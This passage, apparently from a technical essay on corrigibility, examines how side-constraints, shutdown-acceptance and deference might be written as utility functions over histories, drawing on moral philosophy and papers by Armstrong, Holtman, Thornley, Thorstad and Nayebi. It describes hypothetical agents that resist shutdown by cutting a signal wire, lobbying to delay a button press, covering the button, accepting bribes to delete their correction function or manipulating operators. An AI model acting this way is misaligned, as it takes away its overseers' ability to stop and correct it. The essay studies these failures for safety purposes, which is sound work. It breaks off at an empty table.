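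People also disagree about which goals concern states. The essay *Consequentialism & corrigibility* contrasts "the humans will remain in control" with "the humans will ultimately wind up in control". A plan that takes power from people now and returns it much later satisfies only the second. The essay concludes that no ranking of future states captures the first, if "future" means long after the plan is complete. In the comments, its author allows that a preference about future states may concern several dates, such as the years 3000 and 4000, as long as events during the plan don't play a large part in the decision. A commenter objects that remaining in control means being in control at every future moment, which sounds like a preference about states, and sees no reason to leave out the time during the plan.

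Another commenter on the essay points out that the laws of physics are reversible, so a sufficiently detailed final state determines what came before it. A utility function could then give a high score to final states that result from acceptable histories and a low score to the rest. On this view, the corridor's final state leaves out the robot's route only because we describe that state by a cell number instead of in full physical detail.

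## What does it cost to write a side-constraint over histories?

Unlike a function of the final cell, a utility function over histories can penalise the robot for moving on step 2, because the history includes its second action. The same method works for any rule about the agent's own conduct, if someone can write a test for whether the rule has been broken. The result depends on whose violations the penalty covers.

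*Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) describes a case in which someone else will kill two innocent people unless you kill one. A side-constraint against killing forbids you to kill the one. The philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought rights are side-constraints, contrasted them with a "utilitarianism of rights", which minimizes violations and so tells you to kill the one.

### The penalty and its parts

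Let V(h) be the value of whatever else the agent is trying to achieve, and let n(h) be the number of times the agent itself breaks the constraint in history h. Then define

U(h) = V(h) − M × n(h),

where M is a positive number. If n counted everybody's violations, the killing in Brown's case would improve the total from −2M to −M. Since n counts only the agent's own, the killing costs M and refusing costs nothing. The agent refuses as long as M is larger than whatever V gains from the killing.

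In the corridor, V can be the number of the final cell, and n is 1 if the robot moves on step 2. A robot that always moves scores 3 − M, and one that waits only on step 2 scores 2. So any M above 1 is enough to make the robot wait on step 2.

To specify U, we need V, a test for violations, a way to pick out the agent's own actions, a value for M, and a rule for combining the terms. It is hardest to estimate how much detail the test requires, and the other parts turn out to require little.

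Picking out the agent's own actions takes almost no extra bits in this notation, because the entries a1, a2 and so on are the agent's actions by definition. It would take more if the function received a description of the whole world, since singling out one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits (2^33 is roughly 8.6 billion). Howard argues in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* that moral theories in general build in constraints by assessing states from a first-person perspective, and a history written as "my actions and my observations" already has that perspective. Counting everyone's violations may even take more bits than counting only the agent's own, because the program then has to recognise other people's lies or killings in the agent's observations.

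An agent can still get around the constraint by paying someone else to lie, which keeps n at 0 unless the test also covers arranging a lie.

Writing M = 1,000 takes about ten bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends. A much larger value can take only a few more bits if it has a short expression, such as 10^100, whereas an arbitrary seven-digit number takes about 23. How large M must be depends on V. If V never varies by more than B, any M above B guarantees that a history with fewer violations ranks above a history with more. If V has no upper limit, a big enough gain in V will outweigh any fixed M.

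Some philosophers would welcome that. In *Consequentializing Constraints*, Portmore (2021) rejects outright an absolute ban on all killing, but finds it plausible that nobody may intentionally kill an innocent, non-threatening person against their will for less than 1,000 units of good. On a view like this, choosing the value of M is a moral judgement.

The agent could also combine the terms by strict priority, comparing histories by n first and using V only to break ties. The philosopher James Dreier proposed this in 1993 for absolute constraints. Strict priority is as short to state as subtraction and doesn't need M, but it gives each history two numbers instead of one. When V is bounded and the agent knows what its actions will lead to, both rules rank histories in the same order if M is large enough.

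### One violation now or five later

Suppose an agent has to break the constraint either once now or five times later. The penalty is M if it breaks it now and 5M if it waits, so an agent that maximises U breaks it now. A side-constraint in Nozick's sense forbids this, and Portmore explains that it does so even when the agent's end is to minimise its own forbidden acts.

The formula can be repaired by halving the weight of a violation at each later step:

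U(h) = V(h) − M × Σ nₜ(h) / 2^(t−1),

where nₜ is 1 if the agent breaks the constraint on step t and 0 otherwise. Over six steps, a violation on step 1 has weight 1. Violations on all five later steps have a combined weight of

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 = 31/32.

With M = 1,000, breaking the constraint now lowers utility by 1,000 and avoids a loss of only 968.75, so the agent refuses unless the violation raises V by more than 31.25.

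The same reasoning works at any step of any finite run. The weights of all later steps add up to less than the weight of the current step, and the shortfall equals the weight of the last step, 1/2^(T−1) for a run of T steps. The agent therefore never breaks the constraint to prevent its own later violations if

M / 2^(T−1) > B.

If B is 5, M has to be above 160 for six steps and above 5 × 2^99, or about 3 × 10^30, for 100 steps. Even that large number has a short description, so the repair adds only a few symbols and the bits needed to specify T.

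If the weights halve at each step and the run has no end, the weights of all later steps add up to exactly the weight of the current one. If each weight is a third of the one before, the later weights add up to half the current one. But the weights still shrink towards zero, so the penalty for a late violation becomes small relative to the gains in V unless those gains also shrink over time.

The repair may not be an improvement for every constraint. Portmore discusses Joe, who has promised to help three friends, Mark, Bill and Frank, move house in the same week. Joe can keep either his promise to Mark or his promises to the other two. Intuitively, he should break his promise to Mark. But if breaking it would only enable someone else to keep their own promises to Bill and Frank, Joe should keep it. The plain count gives both verdicts. Under the halved weights, if Mark moves first, Joe should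 keep his promise to Mark in the first case too, because breaking it counts for 1, while breaking the other two counts for 1/2 and 1/4.

The philosopher Frances Kamm describes a case that seems to favour the repair. A man has set a bomb that will kill five people unless he shoots a sixth and puts the body over the bomb. Kamm finds it counterintuitive that shooting would be permissible. If n is the number of people he kills, the plain formula requires him to shoot, since he would then kill one person instead of five.

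Portmore's reply changes what n counts. He proposes a constraint against treating people merely as means, which the man already broke with respect to the five when he set the bomb. That violation stays in the history whatever he does next, and shooting the sixth person would add another. A test that counts such acts rather than the resulting deaths therefore forbids the shooting without time weights, provided M outweighs the lives at stake. So whether a constraint needs the halved weights depends partly on how its violation test works.

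### Constraints under risk

An agent often can't be sure whether an action would break a constraint. Suppose an action would raise V by g but has a probability p of being a violation. Its expected effect on U is

g − M × p.

With a violation penalty of M = 1,000, a gain of 5 justifies up to a 0.5 per cent chance of violation, and a gain of 500 justifies up to 50 per cent. An agent that would never knowingly break the constraint will therefore still risk breaking it for a gain.

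Not everyone would call this a failure to respect the constraint. Portmore considers a side-constraint that permits a chance p of murdering someone only if the act saves at least p × 1,000 lives. In his example, Paola can spin a wheel that is certain to save 499 lives but has a 0.5 chance of killing a bystander. The constraint forbids the spin because it would have to save at least 500. If V counts lives saved and M is 1,000, the penalty formula gives 499 − 500 = −1, so it forbids the spin too. A constraint whose exception scales with the risk in this way forbids the same acts as the penalty formula.

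If the constraint instead has strict priority, the agent first minimises the expected number of violations, so an extra one-in-a-billion chance of a violation outweighs any gain in V. Almost every action carries some such chance. A driver who gave strict priority to never killing anyone would choose routes by tiny differences in risk, and where she wanted to go would hardly ever affect her choice.

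No ordinary utility function reproduces strict priority for all gambles, because strict priority violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity axiom. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the axiom requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good as B. Let A be a gain of 5, B no change, and C a violation. Under strict priority, no such gamble exists, because any chance of C makes the gamble worse than B, and with no chance of C it is simply A, which is better than B. A penalty can still imitate strict priority when the agent's choices are limited. If the expected numbers of violations for any two options are either equal or at least one-millionth apart, and V varies by at most 5, any penalty M above five million gives the same ranking as strict priority.

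A possible compromise forbids an act only when the chance that it violates the constraint exceeds some threshold. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, test this with a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. Shooting him may be legitimate defence if he is, but otherwise it kills an innocent man.

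The difficulty appears with two skiers, each threatening a different group. Suppose the threshold is 5 per cent and each skier has an independent 4 per cent chance of being innocent. Shooting either one alone is permissible. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84 per cent, so shooting both is forbidden. Smith and Jackson conclude that absolutist theories cannot satisfactorily handle uncertainty.

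An absolutist could reply that the threshold applies to each possible victim separately. Each skier then faces a 4 per cent chance of wrongful death, and neither has grounds to complain about the combined risk. But this rule would also permit shooting a hundred such skiers, of whom about four would be innocent. The penalty formula avoids the conflict because it adds the expected penalties together. If the two skiers threaten different people and each shooting is worthwhile by itself, shooting both is worthwhile too.

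The threshold rule also requires a more complex utility function. The function must count the actions that had more than a 5 per cent chance of being violations when the agent took them. The history doesn't include those chances, so the function must contain a model of the environment to calculate them.

Later writers have looked for versions of absolutism that handle risk better. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, define absolutism as the view that no number of lesser considerations can outweigh certain moral ones. For example, an absolutist might save one life rather than prevent mild headaches, however many there were. They argue that absolutists can answer the objections about risk with orthodox expected utility theory. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn, in *Absolutism and its Limits*, think it is untenable to treat lives as infinitely more important than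 headaches, because then no benefit could outweigh even the smallest risk to a life. They describe an alternative that seems more promising, which is to limit the total value of the lesser goods.

To see how a limit helps, suppose that k headaches together are as bad as 1 − 1/2^k, which never reaches 1, and that a death is as bad as 100. Saving a life for certain is then better than preventing any number of headaches. But preventing a single headache, worth 0.5, is better than a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a life, worth 0.1. The drawback is that later headaches hardly matter, as the twenty-first adds less than a millionth to the total.

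The penalty formula works the same way if V has a limit. When V can vary by at most 10 and M is 1,000, no gain justifies more than a 1 per cent chance of a violation. A designer can therefore cap the risk by specifying the limit on V.

### Restating moral rules as rankings of outcomes

Philosophers have long debated encodings like these under the name "consequentialising". To consequentialise a moral theory is to rank outcomes so that an act is right under the theory exactly when no alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. Dreier's method is to count whatever features of an action are relevant under the theory as part of its consequences. Portmore (2007) argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* that this can be done for any plausible theory. An "outcome" in this debate usually covers everything that would be true if the person acted, including the act itself, so it resembles a history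 more than a final world-state.

In his later paper, Portmore argues that the restated version of a constraint is also simpler. Both sides should accept that people ought to have certain ends, such as saving lives and keeping promises, and ought to pursue them as well as they can, other things being equal. Weighing these ends explains why you may break a promise to help a friend move if doing so would save someone's leg, but not if it would only stop two strangers from breaking similar promises. The side-constraint theorist needs an additional rule that includes all the right exceptions.

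This is a reason to think the penalty form can be shorter than an explicit prohibition. It is most convincing for rules with many exceptions, although the penalty form must also specify the weights of the various ends, which could take as many bits as the exceptions would. It doesn't apply to a rule like "never move on step 2", which has no exceptions.

Brown denies that every moral theory can be restated. He counts a theory as consequentialist only if exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds gives the right acts for everybody. He proves that a theory meets this definition if and only if it satisfies three conditions:

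- Any two people choosing between the same worlds get the same verdict.
- There is always at least one permissible option.
- If x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is never right in another choice where x is available.

Side-constraints violate the first condition. Suppose Ann violates a right and Ben violates none in one world, while Ben violates a right and Ann violates none in another. If each had to choose between these worlds, Ann should choose the one where Ben is the violator, and Ben should choose the one where Ann is. No single ranking of the two worlds supports both choices.

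We might try ranking pairs of a world and a person, so that the same world can rank differently for Ann and Ben. Brown replies that many different rankings of pairs then give the same verdicts, because it never matters how Ann's pairs compare with Ben's. So there is still no single thing, "the good", that everyone ought to maximise. He concludes only that side-constraints aren't consequentialist in his sense, not that they are incoherent.

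Violating the first condition is harmless for a robot, because a utility function describes one agent. Two robots can run copies of the same program, each counting its own violations.

Brown's third condition seems more of a threat because it appears to conflict with the result that every policy maximises some utility function over histories. He uses a theory on which an option is right if it contains at least 80 per cent of the well-being in the best alternative. An option worth 80 is then right if the others are worth 100 and 60, but wrong if they are worth 100 and 120, while an option worth 100 is right in both cases. No fixed ranking can produce these verdicts. A policy-matching utility can produce behaviour that fits them, because the two choices follow different histories and it may score the same option differently after each.

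The second condition does involve a real loss, because some absolutists believe in dilemmas in which everything a person could do is wrong. An agent with a utility function and a finite list of options always has at least one optimal option, and its utility function doesn't mark that option as wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Dreier considers theories with such dilemmas implausible anyway.

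Other critics accept that the restatement gives the same verdicts but think it leaves out something important. The philosopher Mark Schroeder argues that "better relative to Ann" is a technical notion that people don't grasp until they learn the theory, so the appeal of the ordinary thought that we may always do what is best can't carry over to it. W. D. Ross held that if a broken promise is bad, it is bad because breaking promises is wrong. The restatement instead explains the wrongness by the badness.

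These objections concern why an act is wrong, which doesn't affect description length, because the length of the shortest program for U depends only on the numbers U returns. The philosopher Seth Lazar restates his own moral theory for a similarly practical purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wants to apply decision theory to cases where people have imperfect information, and he doesn't claim that outcomes explain right and wrong.

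An objection in *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* poses a dilemma for anyone who restates Kantian ethics or Aristotelian virtue ethics in consequentialist terms. Either the restatement omits features that matter to the original theory and gets some verdicts wrong, or it includes them and is no longer a substantive form of consequentialism. Whatever we call the second version, it has to contain everything the original theory uses to reach its verdicts.

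You can also go in the other direction and "Kantianise" utilitarianism by declaring that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises happiness. The theory is now Kantian in form, but that definition contains all of utilitarianism. Changing a theory's form adds only a short clause to its description and leaves the rest as long as before.

### The price of the violation test

For "do not move on step 2", the violation test checks whether the second action in the history is "move", which takes only a few symbols to program. The subtraction and M take a few more, as do the halved weights if the designer wants them. If the rule were "do not deceive", everything except the test and the values of M and T could stay the same.

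A test for deception would be much longer. Roughly, an agent deceives someone if it deliberately gets them to believe something it thinks is false. A history contains only actions and observations, so the program would have to infer what the other person believes, what the agent believes, and why it acted. If an honest mistake and a lie produce the same history, every utility function over histories must give them the same utility.

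Philosophers' definitions of similar concepts show how much a test may have to include. For Portmore, you treat a person merely as a means if three conditions hold. First, you behave towards them in some way for the sake of an end, intending some aspect of them to contribute to it. Second, they haven't freely consented in the light of all the relevant information. Third, they could reasonably refuse to consent. They can reasonably refuse if, for instance, their own reasons against the treatment are at least as strong as anyone else's reasons for it. "Consent", "relevant" and "reasonably" would each need their own test.

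There may be no fact about whether some histories violate the constraint. Portmore describes a sniper who shoots a man carrying a gun into a school. On Portmore's definition, the killing is murder only if it wasn't necessary to protect others from the man. If the man could freely have chosen whether to attack, there may be no fact about what he would have done if the sniper hadn't shot him. In another of Portmore's cases, there may be no fact about whether a woman was too drunk to make a genuine promise. A utility function must still assign these histories a number, so its designer needs a rule for borderline cases.

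Goals without side-constraints can require all of this description too. An agent whose goal is a world with as few deceived people as possible also needs a test for deception, and it has to apply the test to everyone. If the agent's model of the world already includes the concept of deception, both goals can use it. The side-constraint then adds the restriction to the agent's own acts, the penalty and perhaps the time weights, which together take a few dozen symbols at most. If pressing a certain button is one of a paperclip-maker's listed actions, a rule against ever pressing it makes the goal only slightly longer to describe.

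## What does it cost to write shutdown-acceptance and deference over histories?

A short utility function over histories can give the robot in the corridor both a goal and the shutdown rule, without the extra bit that a utility over final cells needed. Its utility is the number of its final cell, minus 10 if it ever moves after a red light. As before, its best policy is to move until the first red light and then wait. It ends in cell 1 half the time and in cells 2 and 3 a quarter of the time each, so its average utility is 1.75. A robot that always moves reaches cell 3, but it incurs the penalty three-quarters of the time, whenever either of the first two lights is red. Its average utility is 3 − 10 × 3/4 = −4.5.

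The formula uses only the final cell, the colour of the light, the robot's later moves and the number 10. It produces obedience because the light is random and the robot can't influence it.

### A robot that can reach the lamp

We can give the robot a third action, which is to spend a step cutting a wire so that the light stays green for the rest of the run. A robot that does this on step 1 and then moves twice always ends in cell 2. It scores 2, which is more than 1.75, and it never moves after a red light, so the formula that produced obedience now rewards the robot for blocking the operator's signal.

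If we subtract another 10 for cutting the wire, the robot might instead cover its camera or talk the operator out of using the switch. The designer would have to anticipate each trick, as with the penalty for "disable" in Turner's correction model.

The policy-matching utility for "move until the first red light, then wait" avoids this problem, because cutting the wire isn't part of the policy and so loses a point. This utility function is also short, but it gives the robot no reason to find a way round a crate left in the corridor. People want an agent that works out its own means to a goal and still lets them stop it, and the difficulty comes from combining the two.

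Deference can take the same form as the shutdown rule. If the operator can display any instruction, let

U(h) = V(h) − M × (number of steps on which the agent departs from the instruction),

where V is the value of the task and M is a large penalty. Shutdown is the case where the only instruction is to stop. Carey and Everitt concentrate on that case in *Human Control* (2023) because they think solving it is probably key to handling arbitrary instructions. An agent with this utility also has a reason to influence the instructions, since it does better if the operator tells it to do what helps V.

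### Compensating the agent for a press

In 2010 Stuart Armstrong suggested utility indifference, which compensates the agent with exactly the utility it loses when someone presses its shutdown button. Armstrong, Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky analysed a version of it in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*.

That paper set five requirements, which *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) restates. The agent's utility function should make it shut down when someone presses the button. It should give the agent no incentive to prevent the press or to cause it. Any sub-agents the agent builds should also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

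In the 2015 model, the agent takes an action a1, makes an observation o and takes a second action a2. The utility function scores the whole sequence, so it is history-based. Let U_N be the normal utility and U_S a utility that rewards shutting down. Then

U(a1, o, a2) = U_N(a1, o, a2) if nobody presses the button, and U_S(a1, o, a2) + C(a1) if somebody does.

The compensation is

C(a1) = E[U_N | a1, no press] − E[U_S | a1, press],

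where E stands for the average the agent expects. Suppose it expects 10 if it keeps running and 4 if it shuts down. Then C is 6, and it gets 10 either way.

To see that this works in general, let p be the probability of a press after a1. The expected utility of a1 is

p × (E[U_S | a1, press] + C(a1)) + (1 − p) × E[U_N | a1, no press] = E[U_N | a1, no press].

The probability p has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by changing p alone. The formula requires a test for the press, a second utility function, and two expectations, but no terms for wires, cameras or persuasion. To calculate the expectations, the agent needs a model of its environment and a prediction of its own second action.

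But the agent still has an incentive to make an unpressed button a sign of a good outcome. Suppose an agent is digging a mine that is equally likely to contain ore worth 10 or no ore. If it leaves the button alone, and people's decision to press doesn't depend on the ore, its expected utility given no press is 5. If it first builds a device that presses the button whenever the mine is empty, then no press means there is ore, and that expected utility rises to 10. So the agent builds the device and causes its own shutdown half the time. The 2015 paper called this managing the news.

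What would happen after a press doesn't affect the choice of a1 either, because the compensation cancels it. The agent therefore has no reason to repair a broken button. If a helper robot that ignores the button is slightly cheaper to build than one that obeys it, the agent builds the one that ignores it. According to Holtman, the 2015 paper contains a proof that the designs it covers don't meet the requirement about sub-agents.

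### Holtman's car factory

Holtman attributes part of that failure to modelling the agent's utility function as outside the world, where nothing can alter it. His own model makes the reward function part of the world. If an agent later acts on an altered reward function, it will usually score worse by its present one, so it has a reason to protect the present one, including the part about shutdown. World-states in his model contain a complete record of the past, so a reward that depends on world-states can depend on anything in the history.

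His simulated agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. A petrol car earns 2 before people press a "stop petrol cars" button and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. In each step, the agent can either build ten cars or build nine petrol cars and lobby people to press the button earlier or later. If it doesn't lobby, people press the button at the end of step 6.

Without a correction, the agent lobbies to delay the button press. When each act of lobbying delays it by 1.5 steps or more, people never press the button during the run.

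One remedy is to change only what electric cars earn after the button press. With weaker lobbying, at 0.6 steps per act, the agent stops lobbying if they earn exactly 2, which is what petrol cars earned before the press. If they earn 1.5, it lobbies for a later press, and if they earn 2.5, it lobbies for an earlier one. The resulting utility function is fixed and easy to write down, but the designer has to find the right number before starting the agent. If people choose the number when they press the button, the agent can lobby them about that instead of the timing.

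Holtman credits Armstrong with the insight that the agent can calculate the balance itself when somebody presses the button. Holtman's correction function adds a single payment at that moment:

f = V_N − V_S.

V_N is what an agent maximising the normal reward would earn from that point on, and V_S is what an agent maximising the after-press reward would earn.

If people press after step 6, 19 steps are left. Without Holtman's discounting, petrol production would have earned 20 × 19 = 380 over those steps, and electric production earns 10 × 19 = 190. The correction adds the difference, 190, so the agent ends up with 380 whether or not anyone presses. Lobbying loses it one car per step and gains it nothing. In the simulation, the corrected agent never lobbied at any of the five strengths Holtman reports, from 0.2 to 5 steps per act.

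He proves that an agent with this correction, plus a further term, satisfies all five requirements in a large class of environments that excludes hostile ones. In one of his examples, a visitor offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes its correction function. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then starts lobbying. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, it accepts only when offered at least 5,006 cars. However, a very high penalty could make the agent devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from meteorites. The agent would also hand over two cars to anyone who made a barely credible threat to alter its reward function.

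Small side effects can also upset the agent's indifference. The agent may disable the button if doing so happens to raise the factory's output by 1 per cent for that step, but will leave it alone if doing so lowers output by 1 per cent. Holtman's solution is to build the button so that interfering with it always lowers the agent's utility. The formula for f doesn't guarantee this, so designers have to specify part of shutdown-acceptance in the hardware instead of the utility function.

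### Thornley's theorems

Perhaps a designer could avoid these calculations by choosing an ordinary set of preferences over histories with no reason to touch the button. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, shows how hard this is. His agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Say that these actions make the probability of a press 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9. If running on is worth 10 to the agent and being shut down is worth 4, then

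- leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7
- preventing a press is worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4
- causing a press is worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6.

The agent tries to prevent the press. If we swap the 10 and the 4, it tries to cause one.

Thornley's First Theorem generalises this to agents that may not have a utility function. It requires their preferences to be transitive and not to depend on which other options are available. The agents must also think at least one step ahead, prefer better chances of whatever they like more, and not mind shifting probability between things they are indifferent between. Finally, they must be indifferent between histories that differ only in whether they tried to manipulate the button.

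The Second Theorem shows why an agent that can compare any two options can rarely have no preference between running on and shutting down. For example, an agent might discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. It can then be indifferent about at most six of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a long run with three facts to that short run.

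According to the Third Theorem, the agent will sometimes give something up to get what it prefers. Suppose it would give up one fact today to gain two tomorrow, and that it is indifferent between "five facts today, then shutdown" and "five today, three tomorrow". It prefers "four today, five tomorrow" to "five today, three tomorrow", so it must also prefer "four today, five tomorrow" to "five facts today, then shutdown", which means it will sacrifice a fact to keep running. Thornley finds that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice, and an agent with no patience is hardly useful.

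A history-based utility can escape the First Theorem by penalising attempts to manipulate the button, as we penalised the robot for cutting the wire. Thornley doubts we could rely on this. The concept of manipulation seems complex, and he doesn't see how we could become confident that training had produced a general and strong enough aversion to it. The penalty has to treat avoiding shutdown by deceiving the user as resistance, but not avoiding it by doing good work.

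Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that we should look at what an agent prefers once someone has asked it to stop. His dog likes to eat disgusting things, but prefers to drop them when told to. Likewise, an agent that respects human preferences could rank "request, then compliance" above "request, then resistance", even if it is indifferent to button-pushing when nobody has asked for anything. A utility function over histories can represent this ranking because a history includes the request.

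The reply works against the claim that all reasonable agents must be indifferent to manipulating the button. But in Thorstad's set-up the person makes the request before the agent chooses, so the agent can't influence the request, just as the original robot couldn't influence the light. A ranking that only compares responses to a request gives an agent no reason to let people make one.

Thorstad also argues that a request to shut down is evidence that continuing is dangerous. Suppose an agent values human welfare and thinks continuing has a 99.9 per cent chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000. Continuing has an expected value of 8.99. If an urgent request to stop raises the chance of catastrophe to 5 per cent, the expected value falls to −40.5, and the agent shuts down without any clause about shutdown in its utility function. Omitting that clause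 shortens the function's description, but the function now has to specify human welfare.

### Having no preference about when to stop

Thornley's own proposal, set out in detail in 2025, drops the assumption that an agent can compare any two options. He would train agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST, where a trajectory is a history and its length is the time until the agent gets the shutdown signal. The fact-finding agent would still prefer five facts to four when the trajectories are the same length. It would have no preference between a shorter trajectory and a longer one, however many facts each contained, and would choose at random.

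No utility function over histories represents these preferences. Suppose S4 and S5 are short runs with four and five facts, and L is a long run. To show no preference between L and either short run, the function would have to give all three the same number, but it must give S5 a higher number than S4.

Thornley replaces the single function with one utility function for each length. Real agents can't choose their lengths with certainty, so he adds further conditions under which the agent ignores how its actions affect the chance of each length. With lengths 1 to n all possible, it chooses the option X with the largest

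u₁(X) + u₂(X) + ... + uₙ(X),

where each term is the expected utility of X if the run has that length. An ordinary expected utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length given X. He sets the scales of the separate functions by choosing which trade-offs between lengths the agent should accept.

For example, an agent picks ten apples a day for one or two days. If it leaves its shutdown switch alone, it has a 10 per cent chance of running for the second day. If it spends some time guarding the switch, it picks one apple fewer but has a 90 per cent chance of running for the second day.

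| | One-day run | Two-day run | Ordinary expected number of apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 apples | 20 apples | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 |
| Guard the switch | 9 apples | 19 apples | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 19 = 18 |

An ordinary maximiser guards the switch, but Thornley's agent leaves it alone because guarding it would mean one fewer apple whatever the length of the run. The agent can still invest. For example, if carrying a ladder to the orchard means one fewer apple on the first day and three more on the second, the agent ends up one apple down in a one-day run and two up in a two-day run, so it carries the ladder.

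The definition needs only a way to tell when the shutdown signal arrives and a set of preferences for each length of history. It is one of the simplest proposals to describe because it doesn't have to define manipulation, human preferences or the ways of disabling a switch. But it relies on resistance to shutdown always leaving the agent with less of what it wants. Suppose a paperclip-making agent builds its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Building elsewhere would mean fewer paperclips, so the agent's preferences don't discourage it from covering the button. Thornley suggests installing several separate switches to guard against accidents like this.

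Ignoring the probability of shutdown also makes the agent reckless. If stealing an extra apple from a neighbour would make people almost certain to shut it down, the agent steals, because it has one more apple whether its run is short or long. Thornley replies that people can then switch it off and retrain it. The agent may also choose actions because they are evidence of good outcomes, even when they don't cause them, although he expects the drawbacks to discourage this in most cases.

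Thorstad objects that an agent sometimes has to run for longer to be useful. He considers a coin-collecting agent that can press a button to extend its run from two steps to five, which gives it time to collect both coins. An ordinary learner tends to press the button. An agent that is neutral about run length chooses at random between short and long runs, even if the long run offers a thousand more coins, so the loss has no upper limit. Whether people should accept this loss depends on how likely other agents are to resist shutdown, and Thorstad thinks the evidence that they are likely to is weaker than many people assume.

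### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, goes back to a single sum and gives deference the largest weight. In his one-step game an assistant can act at once, which disables the off-switch, or wait for a person's reply, or shut itself off. It can also send a message. Its utility is

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅,

and the five components are:

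- U₁ is 1 if the assistant waits for the reply, and −1 if it acts at once or shuts itself off.
- U₂ subtracts any change the assistant causes in the probability that the off-switch works.
- U₃ is 1 if all its messages are true, and −1 otherwise.
- U₄ subtracts the average change in a list of other scores, compared with doing nothing.
- U₅ is the usefulness of the task, which lies between −B and B.

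The weights must decrease down the list, with large enough gaps between them. If B is 1 and the smallest possible non-zero impact on U₄ is also 1, then weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy all of Nayebi's conditions. At worst, an assistant that waits gets 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1. At best, an assistant that doesn't wait gets −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. So waiting is better whatever the task offers. As with the penalty for a side-constraint, the weights take few bits, and the tests take up most of the description.

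Nayebi proves that every optimal assistant in this game waits, keeps the switch working, tells the truth, has the smallest impact it can, and only then pursues the task. If the errors in learning the components are small, the bound on the probability of failure is proportionally small.

This guarantee covers only part of shutdown-acceptance. If the assistant waits and the person replies "off", it shuts down automatically under the rules of the game. The assistant never chooses whether to stop, so the utility function needs no test for whether it stopped.

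The assistant can also be truthful while choosing which truths to tell, like a salesman who mentions only a car's good points. Once the other components are at their maximum, it picks the permitted message with the highest expected U₅, given how the person will respond. If two messages are true and have equally little impact, it sends the one more likely to get a reply that helps its task.

Corrigibility also doesn't ensure a good result. Nayebi describes a person who always replies "on" to an action worth −2, when shutting down would be worth −1. The assistant meets every requirement for corrigibility and still does harm. To prove that people benefit, he has to assume that they reply "off" whenever they expect the action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutting down is not itself harmful on average.

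Over many steps, the proof also holds only if future rewards count for much less than present ones. Unless the designer limits the size of the rewards, each step must count for less than a third as much as the one before. A reward ten steps away then has less than a fifty-thousandth of its full weight. An agent that discounts this steeply is unlikely to do well on long projects.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a related proposal. A non-Archimedean utility gives some considerations strict priority over others. The proposal splits every act into a shutdown variable, which is 0 or 1, and everything else. The agent's preferences about either part should not depend on the other. A robot one apple short of its target would then be as willing to shut down as one that had just started.

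### Stopping on red and stopping because someone chose red

All these proposals rely on a signal, and a rule about a signal can be very short. To reward a robot for stopping when a light is red and continuing when it is green, we only have to compare two entries in the history at each step, the light and the robot's action. Three different robots would earn full reward under this rule. One stops whenever the operator turns the light red. Another cuts the wire so the light stays green, and never stops. A third turns the light red itself whenever it chooses to stop.

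In all three cases the light and the stopping are perfectly correlated, but only the first robot stops because of the operator's decision. Carey and Everitt's model in *Human Control* makes this difference explicit. In the model, the agent's first decision can affect the person's instruction, the instruction can affect the agent's second decision, and that decision can affect whether the agent shuts down. Because the second decision depends on the instruction, a different instruction could have led to a different decision. The agent can manipulate the person through the earlier link, from its first decision to the instruction.

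A history includes only what happened, but whether one event caused another also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the operator turns the light red 60 per cent of the time if the robot tells her that the floor is wet, and 20 per cent of the time if it says nothing. If the remark never stops her from turning the light red, a third of the red lights that follow it would have come anyway, and the remark caused the rest. The robot's actions and observations are the same in both cases, so a utility function over histories must give both cases the same value.

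With a model of the operator, the function could instead penalise the remark for its average effect, a rise of 40 percentage points. The designer would then also have to specify the model, or a way to find it. The penalty would be a mistake if the floor really was wet, since the operator needs to know that. A robot that avoided all influence on her decision would not report its own faults. So the designer also has to distinguish informing her from manipulating her, which is much harder to define than a red light.

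The goal "the humans will remain in control", from the essay *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, needs the same kind of description. People are in control if the agent would have acted differently had they decided differently. To represent this, a utility function has to identify the authorised people, distinguish their decisions from their other actions, and specify how the agent's behaviour depends on those decisions.

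The operator's intentions matter even when the agent has influenced nobody. If she knocks the switch with her elbow, a robot that follows the signal stops, while one that stops only when she intends it to should carry on. The simpler rule of following the signal may well be better here, because an unnecessary stop usually does little harm, and a robot that has to decide whether she meant it has an excuse to keep going.

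### Fixed utilities and recipes for making them

The proposals differ in what they have to describe and in the kind of object they specify:

| Encoding | What it must describe beyond the task | Form |
|---|---|---|
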